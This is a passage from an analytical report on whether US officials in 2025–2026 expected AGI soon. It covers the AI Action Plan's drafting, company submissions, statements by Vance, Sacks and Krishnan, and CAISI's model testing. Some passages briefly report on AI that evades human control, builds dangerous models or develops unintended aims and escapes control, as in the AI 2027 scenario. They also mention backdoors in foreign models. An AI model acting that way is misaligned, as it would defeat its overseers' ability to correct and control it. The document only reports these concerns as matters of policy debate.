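| Competition | The country with "the largest AI ecosystem" wins | Intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects |
| Main obstacle | Slow adoption by large organizations | Models whose inner workings are "poorly understood"; research on interpretability and control |
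| Jobs | AI complements work, "not replacing it" | Scenario planning for different levels of impact; retraining for displaced workers |
| Dangers | Ideological bias, deepfakes, Chinese censorship | New risks "in the near future" from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Data centers | New infrastructure, as with "most general-purpose technologies of the past" | Sites that can withstand attacks by nation-states |
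| Military | Trained staff and automated routine work | Priority access to computing power in an emergency |
| Science | Better datasets and automated laboratories | Funding for "new and transformative paradigms" in AI |

Most of the entries in the right-hand column would make sense to an official who gave AGI no thought. Governments routinely spy on rivals' technology and protect secret data, and models that help people break into computers are dangerous long before they reach AGI. Still, the column shows that the White House expected AI to become considerably more capable within a few years and wanted to find out how. By the standard set out earlier, this fits the hypothesis that US policy still assumed AGI was near but expressed the assumption in new wording.

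The assumption survived in a weaker form, though. Biden's officials had also worried about models that evade human control or build other dangerous models. Neither danger appears in the Action Plan's list of risks to look for in American models. The list is open-ended, and the White House promises in the introduction to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks," so CAISI could test for both. But nearly all the dangers the list names are things people might do with AI. The White House was preparing for a more powerful tool, but much less clearly for AI that acts on its own.

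### How Ball and his colleagues wrote it

Ball's accounts help explain the mixture. Soon after leaving OSTP, he told Statecraft that the office got the job of writing the plan in the first days of the administration and that he did the drafting for most of the process. He had joined only in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, and by late April the text was about 75 percent similar to the published version. He could work that fast because he had done most of the research before he joined. The Action Plan's picture of AI therefore dates largely from early 2025.

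Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree. Instead of letting every agency comment on the whole document, as is usual, he sent each one only the recommendations that concerned it and the paragraph introducing them. This meant running 20 to 40 separate negotiations at once, and he used AI to simulate agencies' likely objections in advance. Other White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication. Agencies saw it only at the last minute, and even then they had to approve only their own parts. No department therefore had to agree with an overall view of where AI was heading, so the Action Plan isn't evidence that the government as a whole held one.

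The plan also lacked force. Ball called it a "should" document with no "shalls," written by an office without a budget or formal power over agencies. It would carry weight as long as the president and his senior staff cared about it. He said the White House chief of staff's horizon was about ten days, so a plan for one to three years was long-term by comparison.

In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ball said he had expected models with frightening cyber abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but Washington "wasn't living in that world." So he wrote both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled," meaning more convinced that AGI was coming and mattered. He hoped they would then reread the document and see it differently. He admitted that critics could call this too clever.

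If that is right, the Action Plan's main drafter assumed that much stronger AI was near and chose wording that people who didn't share the assumption could accept. But he said so in June 2026, when AI had developed roughly as he expected and he was about to join OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Both facts give him reason to stress his foresight. His post on the day the plan was published offers some earlier support. He wrote that he had tried to answer what the government should do today "to ensure America succeeds with advanced AI in the future," using the tools it had and not ones "we might dream up."

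The men who signed the plan spoke differently. Kratsios told his audience at CSIS that fear had driven almost all of the Biden administration's AI decisions and that Washington had spent those years on "hypothetical risks." He recalled that Trump's team had debated during the transition whether to write another AI strategy and decided that it wanted actions. Within weeks of the plan's publication, Sacks called AGI overhyped. The drafter and at least one signatory seem to have held quite different forecasts. They could still agree on the recommendations because those rarely depended on a forecast.

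Time pressure also shaped the text. Ball had wanted to include hospital record-keeping, the veterans' health system, and farming, but dropped them because he lacked the time or wasn't sure enough what to recommend. All three concern the everyday adoption of AI, which the Action Plan otherwise emphasizes, so a topic's absence doesn't always mean the drafters thought it unimportant.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI told the White House

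The administration could not have overlooked the possibility of AGI. More than 10,000 people and organizations answered its request for comments, and two of the leading AI companies raised AGI on the first pages of their responses.

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, sent its submission on March 6. It used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It could use every interface available to a person working at a computer, and work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. This description is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI.

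Anthropic gave different dates for powerful AI in its formal submission and in a summary on its website. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027," an estimate of the earliest likely arrival. In the summary, it wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027," a window of only a few months. The submission's one unconditional forecast is that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration," which means by January 2029.

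Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and expand testing for biological and cyber risks. It thought companies should have to test their models if the evidence showed critical dangers. It also asked for better security at AI companies and tighter chip controls, including on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China. It estimated that by 2027 the computers training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts, and proposed that the country build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by then. It also suggested that officials study how AI might change the tax base.

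A week later, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the American AI industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" but gave no date. The only deadline in the document's opening was 2030, the year by which OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. To show how fast AI was moving, OpenAI noted that computers used to need about 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark and now needed one or two. It also estimated that the price of a given level of ability fell about tenfold every year.

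OpenAI's requests were mostly about markets. It proposed voluntary cooperation with the Commerce Department, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, in return for relief from state laws. It defined the "total addressable market" as every country except China and its few allies, and said the United States should persuade as many of them as possible to build on American AI. It also proposed keeping strict chip controls on China. Like Sullivan, OpenAI sought market share while believing that AGI was approaching, and the White House could have done the same.

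The White House took ideas from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing by CAISI, intelligence on foreign AI projects, data on AI and jobs, and help with security at AI companies all resemble Anthropic's requests. After the plan was published, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. Voluntary cooperation, pressure on states to regulate less, and the export of complete AI packages are closer to OpenAI's requests. The plan sets no target for power supply, and Ball noted in the Statecraft interview that it takes no position on which chips to control, only on enforcing whatever controls exist. It includes several measures that Anthropic had justified with a forecast, but it makes no forecast of its own and gives no date for powerful AI.

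The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank Ball returned to after leaving government, also submitted advice. Its *Developing an AI Action Plan* focused on competition with China, barriers to adoption in the real economy, and the unique nature of AGI, and acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how soon the risks would come. Competition and adoption became central themes of the Action Plan, but AGI did not appear in it.

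### The dispute over the silence

In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Pethokoukis (2025) called the AI Action Plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. He liked its emphasis on building and its rejection of comprehensive regulation, and thought its short-term focus might suffice for the models available then. But he worried that it left the country exposed to machines that could one day outthink their creators and act against their wishes, a chance he described as "likely not zero." He thought a fuller strategy would have considered ideas such as deterrence between rival AI powers, oversight of data centers, and rigorous tests of whether models are aligned with their makers' aims.

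A week later, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, took the opposite view, calling it "a good thing" that the plan didn't mention AGI. It argued that AGI had no clear definition, that the term mattered mainly to people in the industry, and that talk of imminent disruption brought AI companies more users, data and revenue. It argued that policy needed careful, evidence-based decisions about where and how to use AI.

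The point about definitions is a fair objection to the term "AGI", but a company can forecast what AI will do without using the term, as Anthropic had done by listing the abilities it expected and when it expected them. A government can likewise consider how it would respond to an AI that works unsupervised for a week without deciding whether to call it AGI. The companies do have a commercial motive, as Marcus had argued, but their forecasts could still be correct.

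Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave a milder defense. It described the Action Plan as mostly about near-term actions, limited to tools the government already had, and judged that this was "not necessarily to the plan's detriment." The plan reflected many recommendations from the public consultation, and Trump signed three executive orders on the same day to carry some of them out. CSET's defense is a good answer to critics who wanted a grander vision but a weaker one to Pethokoukis, because writing down what officials would do if a test went badly would have taken little effort and no new law.

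*America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, a commentary published online, found the plan's proposals better than expected and "far superior to the rhetoric." That seems right, and it is a reason for caution in interpreting the plan's failure to name AGI. Biden's 2024 memorandum had not named AGI either, so the term's absence in 2025 is not evidence of a change between the two administrations. The change in the dangers that agencies had to look for is better evidence.

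Pethokoukis's underlying complaint also applies to both presidents, because neither document sets a level of AI ability at which the government would act or describes what it would do.

### What agencies had done after a year

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence as of August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed 7 and partly carried out 54, so about 59 percent had produced at least a partial result. Work continued on 9 more, and the auditor could not verify the remaining 33. The standard for completion was fairly low, since "completed" meant that the administration had produced a public administrative output. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals and similar documents. Progress was weakest where success depended on construction, money from Congress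 or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 that the government had done roughly 30 to 40 percent of what he had in mind, which he considered good for eleven months. He singled out nuclear energy, faster connections to the power grid and the military's adoption of AI.

Progress on the recommendations aimed at stronger systems was uneven, with testing furthest along. The Wilson Center pointed to published CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and to a preliminary assessment, conducted with Britain's AI Security Institute, of Kimi K3's cyberattack capabilities. It concluded that the government now had a working evaluation program, though the public record did not show how other agencies used the findings. All three models are Chinese, and these reports reveal little about American models, where new dangers should appear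 first by the Action Plan's reasoning.

The US government had taken early steps toward data centers that could keep out a hostile state. Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum ordered a roadmap for high-security computing. NIST had drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centers with some basic recommendations, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had opened its first cloud system for secret data.

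On biosecurity, the audit found neither the new enforcement rules for DNA screening nor a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. A 2024 screening policy still applied to federally funded research, but it relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, which the White House had wanted to move beyond. The Wilson Center's published account does not discuss the DARPA program on interpretability and control, the Pentagon's emergency access to computing power, or scenario planning for jobs. Some of that work may be secret. For these items, the public audit can't show whether officials were preparing for stronger AI or only mentioning it.

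By the summer of 2026 the gap that Pethokoukis had identified mattered in practice. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security "seems prescient" after major leaps in models' cyber and autonomous abilities, but that the White House had departed from the plan in handling security problems. Ball made a similar complaint about the administration's decision in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. He said that it came with about 90 minutes' notice and confirmed foreign partners' fear that Washington would switch off American AI when it was angry. The Action Plan had asked agencies to look for dangerous abilities and had urged other countries to depend on American models, but it contained no procedure for a model that was both dangerous and already in use abroad.

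## Vance's Paris speech and what other officials said about AGI

Many agencies negotiated the Action Plan, so its wording is weak evidence of what any one official believed, and officials' own remarks are more direct evidence. Vice President JD Vance made the first important remarks at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, three weeks after the inauguration and five months before the plan came out.

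### Four points and a line about safety

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago." That conference was the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held in November 2023.

He then made four main points. The administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" worldwide and make the United States other countries' preferred partner. It opposed excessive regulation, which he said could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free of ideological bias and prevent American AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian censorship. It would also follow a "pro-worker growth path," so that AI created jobs in the United States.

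Vance's best-known line came about halfway through the speech: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building everything from reliable power plants to chip factories. He had just complained that some of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, so the line was partly a criticism of European energy policy. Near the end he added that choosing opportunity did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters," though he did not say which concerns should stay.

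The dangers Vance described all depended on who had the technology, and he never raised the possibility that AI might act on its own. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people." He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He closed with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones.

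Vance did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and expected it mainly to "depend on and transform the world of atoms," meaning factories, hospitals and power plants. The only future date he gave was 2028, when he expected the world to spend about $700 billion on AI, more than half of it in the United States.

Vance said the administration would ensure that "the most powerful AI systems" were built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips. That goal is consistent with racing to AGI, and Sullivan, who did plan for AGI, wanted much the same. But the promise also suited a speech that was largely a sales pitch to foreign governments, so it is weak evidence that Vance expected AGI soon. In *Emergency blog post*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that some of the speech's main themes were roughly what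 people had expected, including the opposition to overregulation and the commitment to American leadership.

### "It will never replace human beings"

Vance came closest to forecasting what AI would be able to do when he spoke about work. He said AI would make people more productive, then added, "It will never replace human beings." He thought AI industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point."

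Vance's claim that people would keep their jobs, like the Action Plan's later promise that AI would complement their work, is hard to reconcile with AGI. Someone who expected AGI by 2028 could still believe it, but they would need a plausible reason, and there are some. Computing power might stay scarce, so that its owners used it only for the most valuable tasks and left the rest to people. Laws could reserve certain jobs for humans, and patients or parents might insist on a human nurse or teacher. Vance gave none of these reasons. He argued that workers get more done with better tools, which is true of tools that need a worker to operate them.

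"Never" is also a stronger claim than most skeptics make. In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Gary Marcus thought AGI by 2029 "awfully unlikely" but expected it in roughly 8 to 15 years, or about 2033 to 2040 counting from 2025.

Vance was more careful later in the speech. He said that the administration refused to see AI as "a purely disruptive technology that will inevitably automate away our labor force," and that almost all of AI's "most immediate applications" supplement people's work. Someone who expected AGI within a few years could accept both statements, because the first doesn't rule out a good deal of disruption and the second is only about the near term.

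He softened the claim again that summer. When the journalist Leighton Woodhouse questioned the Action Plan's optimism, Vance replied that he remained "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job (NTD, *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job*, 2025). Someone who is very skeptical of an outcome can still give it a one-in-ten chance. Vance was also doubting only the most extreme outcome, since AI could eliminate a third of all jobs without destroying everyone's.

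Vance's forecast in Paris that AI would not replace workers was probably more a promise to voters than a prediction. He made it in his fourth point, where he also pledged American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. Still, it became the official line, which made it harder for the government to prepare openly for the possibility that AI will replace workers.

### The statement that the United States did not sign

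The United States also declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, a non-binding pledge in favor of "inclusive and sustainable" AI that more than 60 countries backed, according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* (2025). The signatories included France, India, Canada and China. An unnamed White House official said it would be "inappropriate" to sign before Trump had his own AI action plan, Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported.

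Critics worried mostly about isolation. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told the same program that the United States should not stand alone. Britain also refused to sign the declaration, yet its government went on testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, so a refusal to sign is compatible with taking advanced AI seriously. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" may have been enough to put off a US administration that had just removed references to equity from its own AI policy.

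### What Vance made of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AGI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was its best-known author. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents that take over more and more of its own research. By late 2027 its best system is far better than people at AI research and has aims its makers did not intend. A Chinese company is close behind, so the Americans hesitate to stop. In one ending they race on and lose control, while in the other they slow down in time and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals.

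Vance read *AI 2027*, as he told Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported again that Vance had read the paper when the AI Futures Project published a new proposal in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario." Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He thought the arms race made a pause difficult, and asked whether Americans would end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

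That answer differs greatly in tone from the Paris speech. A country that fell a few months behind in chatbots or office software would not be enslaved. Vance's fear makes sense only if the AI would be so powerful that a short lead could decide the fate of nations, which is the central claim of the race to AGI. He evidently understood that claim and could reason with it. But Douthat had supplied the premise, and Vance gave neither a probability nor a date, so his answer does not show that he thought the scenario likely.

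People who wanted a pause could find either hope or despair in Vance's answer. On the gloomy reading, *AI 2027* was meant to warn the vice president about losing control of AI, but he came away worried about losing to China. That would not be surprising, since the race takes up much of the story. On the hopeful reading, a senior member of an administration committed to "dominance" was asked about pausing AI and did not say no. The hopeful reading seems fair, as far as it goes. American officials had worried about competition with China for a decade before *AI 2027*, so Vance would probably have raised China whatever he had read, and his "I don't know" was less predictable.

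### A lead of "12 months, maybe two years"

Vance told the conservative radio host Glenn Beck that he thought the United States was ahead of China in the race, but that "no one who says we're way ahead should be believed," according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He put the lead at "12 months, maybe two years" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He said this was not much because in AI "six months is a lifetime, 12 months is a generation."

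He also told Beck that if China caught up, the United States "may never, ever have an edge on China in this space again." That sounds like the belief in lasting dominance on which the race to AGI depends, but Vance did not explain why the loss would be permanent. One possible reason is AI that could improve itself. Another is ordinary industrial decline, in which factories close and engineers find other work, and this can happen with or without AGI.

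The examples Vance gave Beck were military and fairly narrow. He said AI was more than a chatbot that helped students write papers, and that he worried about AI that would help China design new weapons and make its missiles far more accurate. He compared falling behind to fighting with muskets against an enemy with M-16 rifles. Better missile guidance does not require AGI, and neither did Buchanan's examples of intelligence analysis and hacking. Vance clearly expected fast progress with serious consequences, but he described AI to Beck as a way to make better weapons, and used that to argue for more energy, more scientists and less regulation.

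### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made the fullest argument about AGI of any official in 2025. He posted it on X on August 9, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a bigger advance. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote, using a dismissive name for people who think AI might bring catastrophe. As he described it, they had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon reach "a godlike superintelligence." He thought the opposite was happening, and gave three observations as evidence:

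- The leading models were clustering around similar scores on performance tests.
- Companies kept leapfrogging one another with new versions, which he said should not be possible once one of them had achieved rapid takeoff.
- Models were specializing in different areas, such as coding, math or personality, so that none was becoming "all-knowing."

Sacks saw strong gains in AI's quality, ease of use and value for money, and called them great engineering. But he said that "Oppenheimer has left the building" and that these gains did not justify "apocalyptic pronouncements."

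He called the situation "Goldilocks," meaning just right. Five large American companies were competing at the frontier, and none had a monopoly. Open-source models offered, by his estimate, 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, although China had invested more heavily in them than the United States. He expected start-ups to build many specialized applications on top of general models, so that no single superintelligence would capture all the value. People and AI were also dividing the work between them. People had to give models context and careful prompts and then check the output, often several times.

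Sacks was also making a political argument. He thought the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power," in which governments used the companies' safety teams to censor and control people, and that having several strong private companies would make this harder. This gave him a reason to welcome evidence against a single winner, because the prospect of one company building an all-powerful AI is among the best arguments for putting the government in charge. That doesn't make his observations false, but it means that he, like the AI companies, had an interest in how soon AGI seemed likely to come.

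In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote that it was unclear which five companies Sacks meant, since at least eight were working at or near the frontier. As evidence against Sacks on jobs, he cited a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded a 140 percent jump in layoffs in July 2025, almost half of them connected to AI and "technological updates." One month of layoffs is weak evidence, and companies may prefer to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

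### How far Sacks denied that AGI was near

Most of Sacks' post is about rapid takeoff and a single winner. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* likewise reported as its main point that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. AGI could still be near without a rapid takeoff or a single winner. For example, five companies could all build it in 2028, a few months apart. Sacks also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between various combinations of people and AI rather than "a single dominant AGI." Such a balance could exist among very powerful systems.

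Sacks's observations count against the idea that a takeoff was already under way in August 2025. If one model had been rapidly improving itself, its rivals should not have been overtaking it. But few people thought a takeoff had started. *AI 2027*, one of the more aggressive forecasts, put it in 2027. Someone who expects a takeoff should also expect several companies to have similar models until it begins, so the clustering Sacks described could not show who was right about the following years. He seems to have partly accepted this, since he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change."

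Models can also have similar test scores at any given moment while the whole group moves rapidly toward AGI. Mowshowitz granted that the competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was closer than one would have expected, but he rejected the idea that everyone's models were about the same and were not improving. He wrote that by the late summer of 2025, nobody would seriously consider using a model from the start of the year except for very unusual purposes. He had changed his own main model several times in that time, usually to one from a different company.

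People interpret even the figures for open-source models differently depending on what they expect from AI. A hospital that wants to summarize its records would find 85 percent of the ability at 15 percent of the price a bargain, while someone who thinks the first AGI will bring a decisive advantage cares mostly about the missing 15 percent of the ability.

Sacks came closer to denying near-term AGI when he wrote about the division of labor between people and machines. He said AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objective function, the goal a system tries to achieve. This is a weak argument against AGI as usually defined, because an AI could take its goals from a manager, as most employees do, and still do nearly all of a company's cognitive work. His remark that people must prompt models heavily and verify their output is a stronger argument, because an AI has not replaced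 a person who has to check its every step. But both remarks described the models of 2025, and "still" allows for improvement.

In the same passage, Sacks called predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself." The sentence is mainly about jobs and mentions AGI only as a comparison. It shows that he thought other people's expectations of AGI were too high, but not by how much. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 could reasonably call it overhyped when companies are promising it for 2027.

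Sacks firmly rejected rapid takeoff and doubted that AGI was as close as AI companies suggested, though he gave no date and left open the possibility of changing his mind. He went well beyond Vance, who had said nothing about AGI in Paris. But most of Sacks's post is also consistent with expecting several companies to reach AGI by 2030.

### Krishnan: "effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, gave the clearest denial by any official in this period that AGI was near. After GPT-5 came out, he wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and a distraction, and was "now effectively proven wrong." Mowshowitz wrote that Krishnan's view "now seems to be an official White House position," but he inferred this from what Krishnan and Sacks had each said. The White House had adopted no formal position on the date of AGI.

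Krishnan did not define "imminent." Mowshowitz thought the claim was reasonable if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready. He thought it was wrong if the word meant within a few years, which is the period that matters for policy. GPT-5 was modestly better than OpenAI's other recent models but far better than the original GPT-4. Users never saw the whole improvement at once because OpenAI had released many models in between. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which Mowshowitz quoted, there were far fewer major releases between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

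Another commentator pointed out that the disappointment with GPT-5 was partly due to its name. OpenAI could have given that name to o3 four months earlier, or waited another four months and given it to an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard in international mathematics and programming competitions. The decision to give it to a relatively cheap, fast model seems unlikely to settle when AGI will arrive.

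Krishnan could have cited better evidence. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of all code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, who expected rapid progress himself, conceded that this had proved "definitively false." He estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of code, and put the share that ended up in working products at 20 to 25 percent. An official who had heard many such forecasts from the industry could fairly discount the next one. But Anthropic had not changed its main forecast. On August 31 its co-founder Jack Clark said things were "pretty well on track" for companies to be able to build powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027.

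Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, argued that a government should act in much the same way whether its best guess for AGI is 6 years away or 15. He thought the chance of very fast change mattered more, and that strategy should change substantially if the probability of AI fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20 to 50 percent. This resembles Sullivan's approach of planning for a distinct possibility. By that standard, Krishnan needed to show that AGI within a few years was very improbable, and a single disappointing model was not enough evidence for that.

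In September, Krishnan made his case for measuring the race by market share at two events in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he also dismissed fears of unchecked AI development at Politico's AI & Tech Summit on September 16. The next day he told Axios that the goal was both economic dominance and national security. His strategy is consistent with his forecast, because if AGI is not about to change everything, there is no reason to fear that a rival will suddenly gain a large lead.

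### Did the White House ever believe it?

Kokotajlo later pushed back the date in *AI 2027*. Krishnan noticed, and Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods." Marcus also claimed that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around near-term AGI. He thought the White House got its ideas from technology podcasts that had promoted *AI 2027* and had refused to let him reply.

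Officials' statements give this claim little support. Sacks, who co-hosts *All-In*, one of the podcasts Marcus named, had called AGI overhyped months after *AI 2027* appeared. Krishnan had called the idea of imminent AGI harmful. A policy built on that idea would have contradicted the stated views of the administration's two leading AI advisers. Marcus is right that parts of *AI 2027* resembled what people in Washington were saying, most obviously about China, but officials had been saying those things long before it was published.

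His account suggests that near-term forecasts had influenced people in the White House. Krishnan would have had little reason to be annoyed if nobody around him had taken *AI 2027* seriously, and Vance, at least, had read it. Ball, who drafted most of the Action Plan, expected much stronger models within a year or so. *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the podcast *Law, disrupted* recorded after Krishnan left the government, credits Krishnan with largely developing the same plan. These accounts could both be true, since Krishnan may have shaped the policy while Ball drafted the text. If so, two of the people most responsible for the plan disagreed about how soon AI would become much more powerful, which may help explain why the plan contains no forecast.

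On the podcast, Krishnan argued that America's lead over China was narrower than many people assumed, and that the government should "let Silicon Valley cook" by cutting regulation and expanding access to computing power. He also wanted allies to have American technology. Vance had told Beck something similar about the lead, although he had talked about weapons.

### The statements by date

The table includes remarks by Ball and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who signed the Action Plan, as well as two documents that Trump signed.

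| Date | Speaker | Claim | Implied timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 11, 2025 | Vance, in Paris | AI is "on par with" the steam engine and "will never replace human beings" | None given; hard to square with near-term AGI |
| May 2025 | Vance, to Douthat | He has read *AI 2027* and does not know whether the US could pause | None given; he treats the scenario as worth discussing |
| July 23, 2025 | Ball, in his newsletter | The government should act now so that America succeeds with "advanced AI in the future" | Stronger AI is coming; no date |
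| July 30, 2025 | Kratsios, at CSIS | Biden's officials spent years on "hypothetical risks" | None |
| August 4, 2025 | Vance, to Woodhouse | He is "very skeptical" that AI will destroy everyone's job | None; mass replacement is unlikely |
| August 9, 2025 | Sacks, on X | Rapid takeoff is not happening, and AGI is "overhyped," but "this could change" | Later than AI companies suggest; no date |
| After GPT-5's release, 2025 | Krishnan, on X | Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Not soon; "imminent" left undefined |
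| September 16–17, 2025 | Krishnan, in Washington | Winning the race means market share | None needed |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump, order on state laws | The country is "in the earliest days of this technological revolution" | Most change lies ahead; no date |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump, security memorandum | AI will be among the most transformative technologies for national security | Agencies should plan for "next-generation" systems; no date |
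| Undated | Vance, to Beck | The US leads China by one or two years, and "six months is a lifetime" | Fast progress; AGI not mentioned |

None of these officials named a year for AGI, whereas Buchanan gave a timeline of "a couple of years" soon after leaving office. Sacks's and Krishnan's statements come closest to supporting the hypothesis that the new administration no longer assumed AGI was near. Vance's position is harder to determine because his statements varied considerably with his audience.

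Vance described the kind of AI that suited his argument both in Paris and when he spoke to Beck's listeners. In Paris he wanted European governments to loosen their rules for American technology companies, and talk of machines beyond human control would have weakened his case. Beck's listeners were more likely to accept a hurried AI policy if it protected them from Chinese weapons. The interview with Douthat is probably the best guide to Vance's thinking, because he was answering a direct question and his answer, that he didn't know, didn't help him promote his policy. Trump's orders are weaker evidence of a personal view, since White House staff usually draft such documents.

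An official's silence about AGI is even weaker evidence of what they expected. An official who privately expected AGI by 2028 had good reasons to keep quiet, because mentioning it would have led to questions about what would happen to people's jobs and why the government had dropped the requirement to report large training runs, and the administration had no popular answer to either. An official who had never thought about AGI would have kept quiet too, so Kratsios's silence about it when he complained about hypothetical risks could fit almost any forecast.

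An outright denial is stronger evidence of what an official believed than silence is. Krishnan could have promoted American chips and models without mentioning AGI, as he did at both events in September. Instead he attacked the idea by name, and he had promised to write about it separately, so he probably meant what he wrote. His view mattered because he and Sacks worked on AI policy every day. Vance outranked them both but had far less time for the subject. If his answer to Douthat was sincere, he was much less sure than they were that the danger could be ruled out.

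## Government testing of the most capable models

The Commerce Department kept testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, whatever Sacks and Krishnan thought about AGI in the summer of 2025. Testing takes money, skilled staff and the cooperation of companies, so it is better evidence of what a government is preparing for than a post on X.

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Biden's AI Safety Institute studied the risks of AI systems and gave guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model.

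On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security," although the institute had no power to regulate. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," but in the next sentence he said that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards." Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation."

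Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would remain inside NIST, serve as the industry's main contact in the government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for national security risks. Lutnick added some tasks that suited a policy of dominance: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden "backdoors" in foreign models, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

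He also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." His list, like the Action Plan a few weeks later, leaves out two dangers from Biden's 2024 memorandum: models that act maliciously on their own and models that build other dangerous models. CAISI can still test for these, since "such as" leaves the list open. But testers can demonstrate a danger only in existing models, and people who worry about AGI are mostly concerned about models that nobody has built yet.

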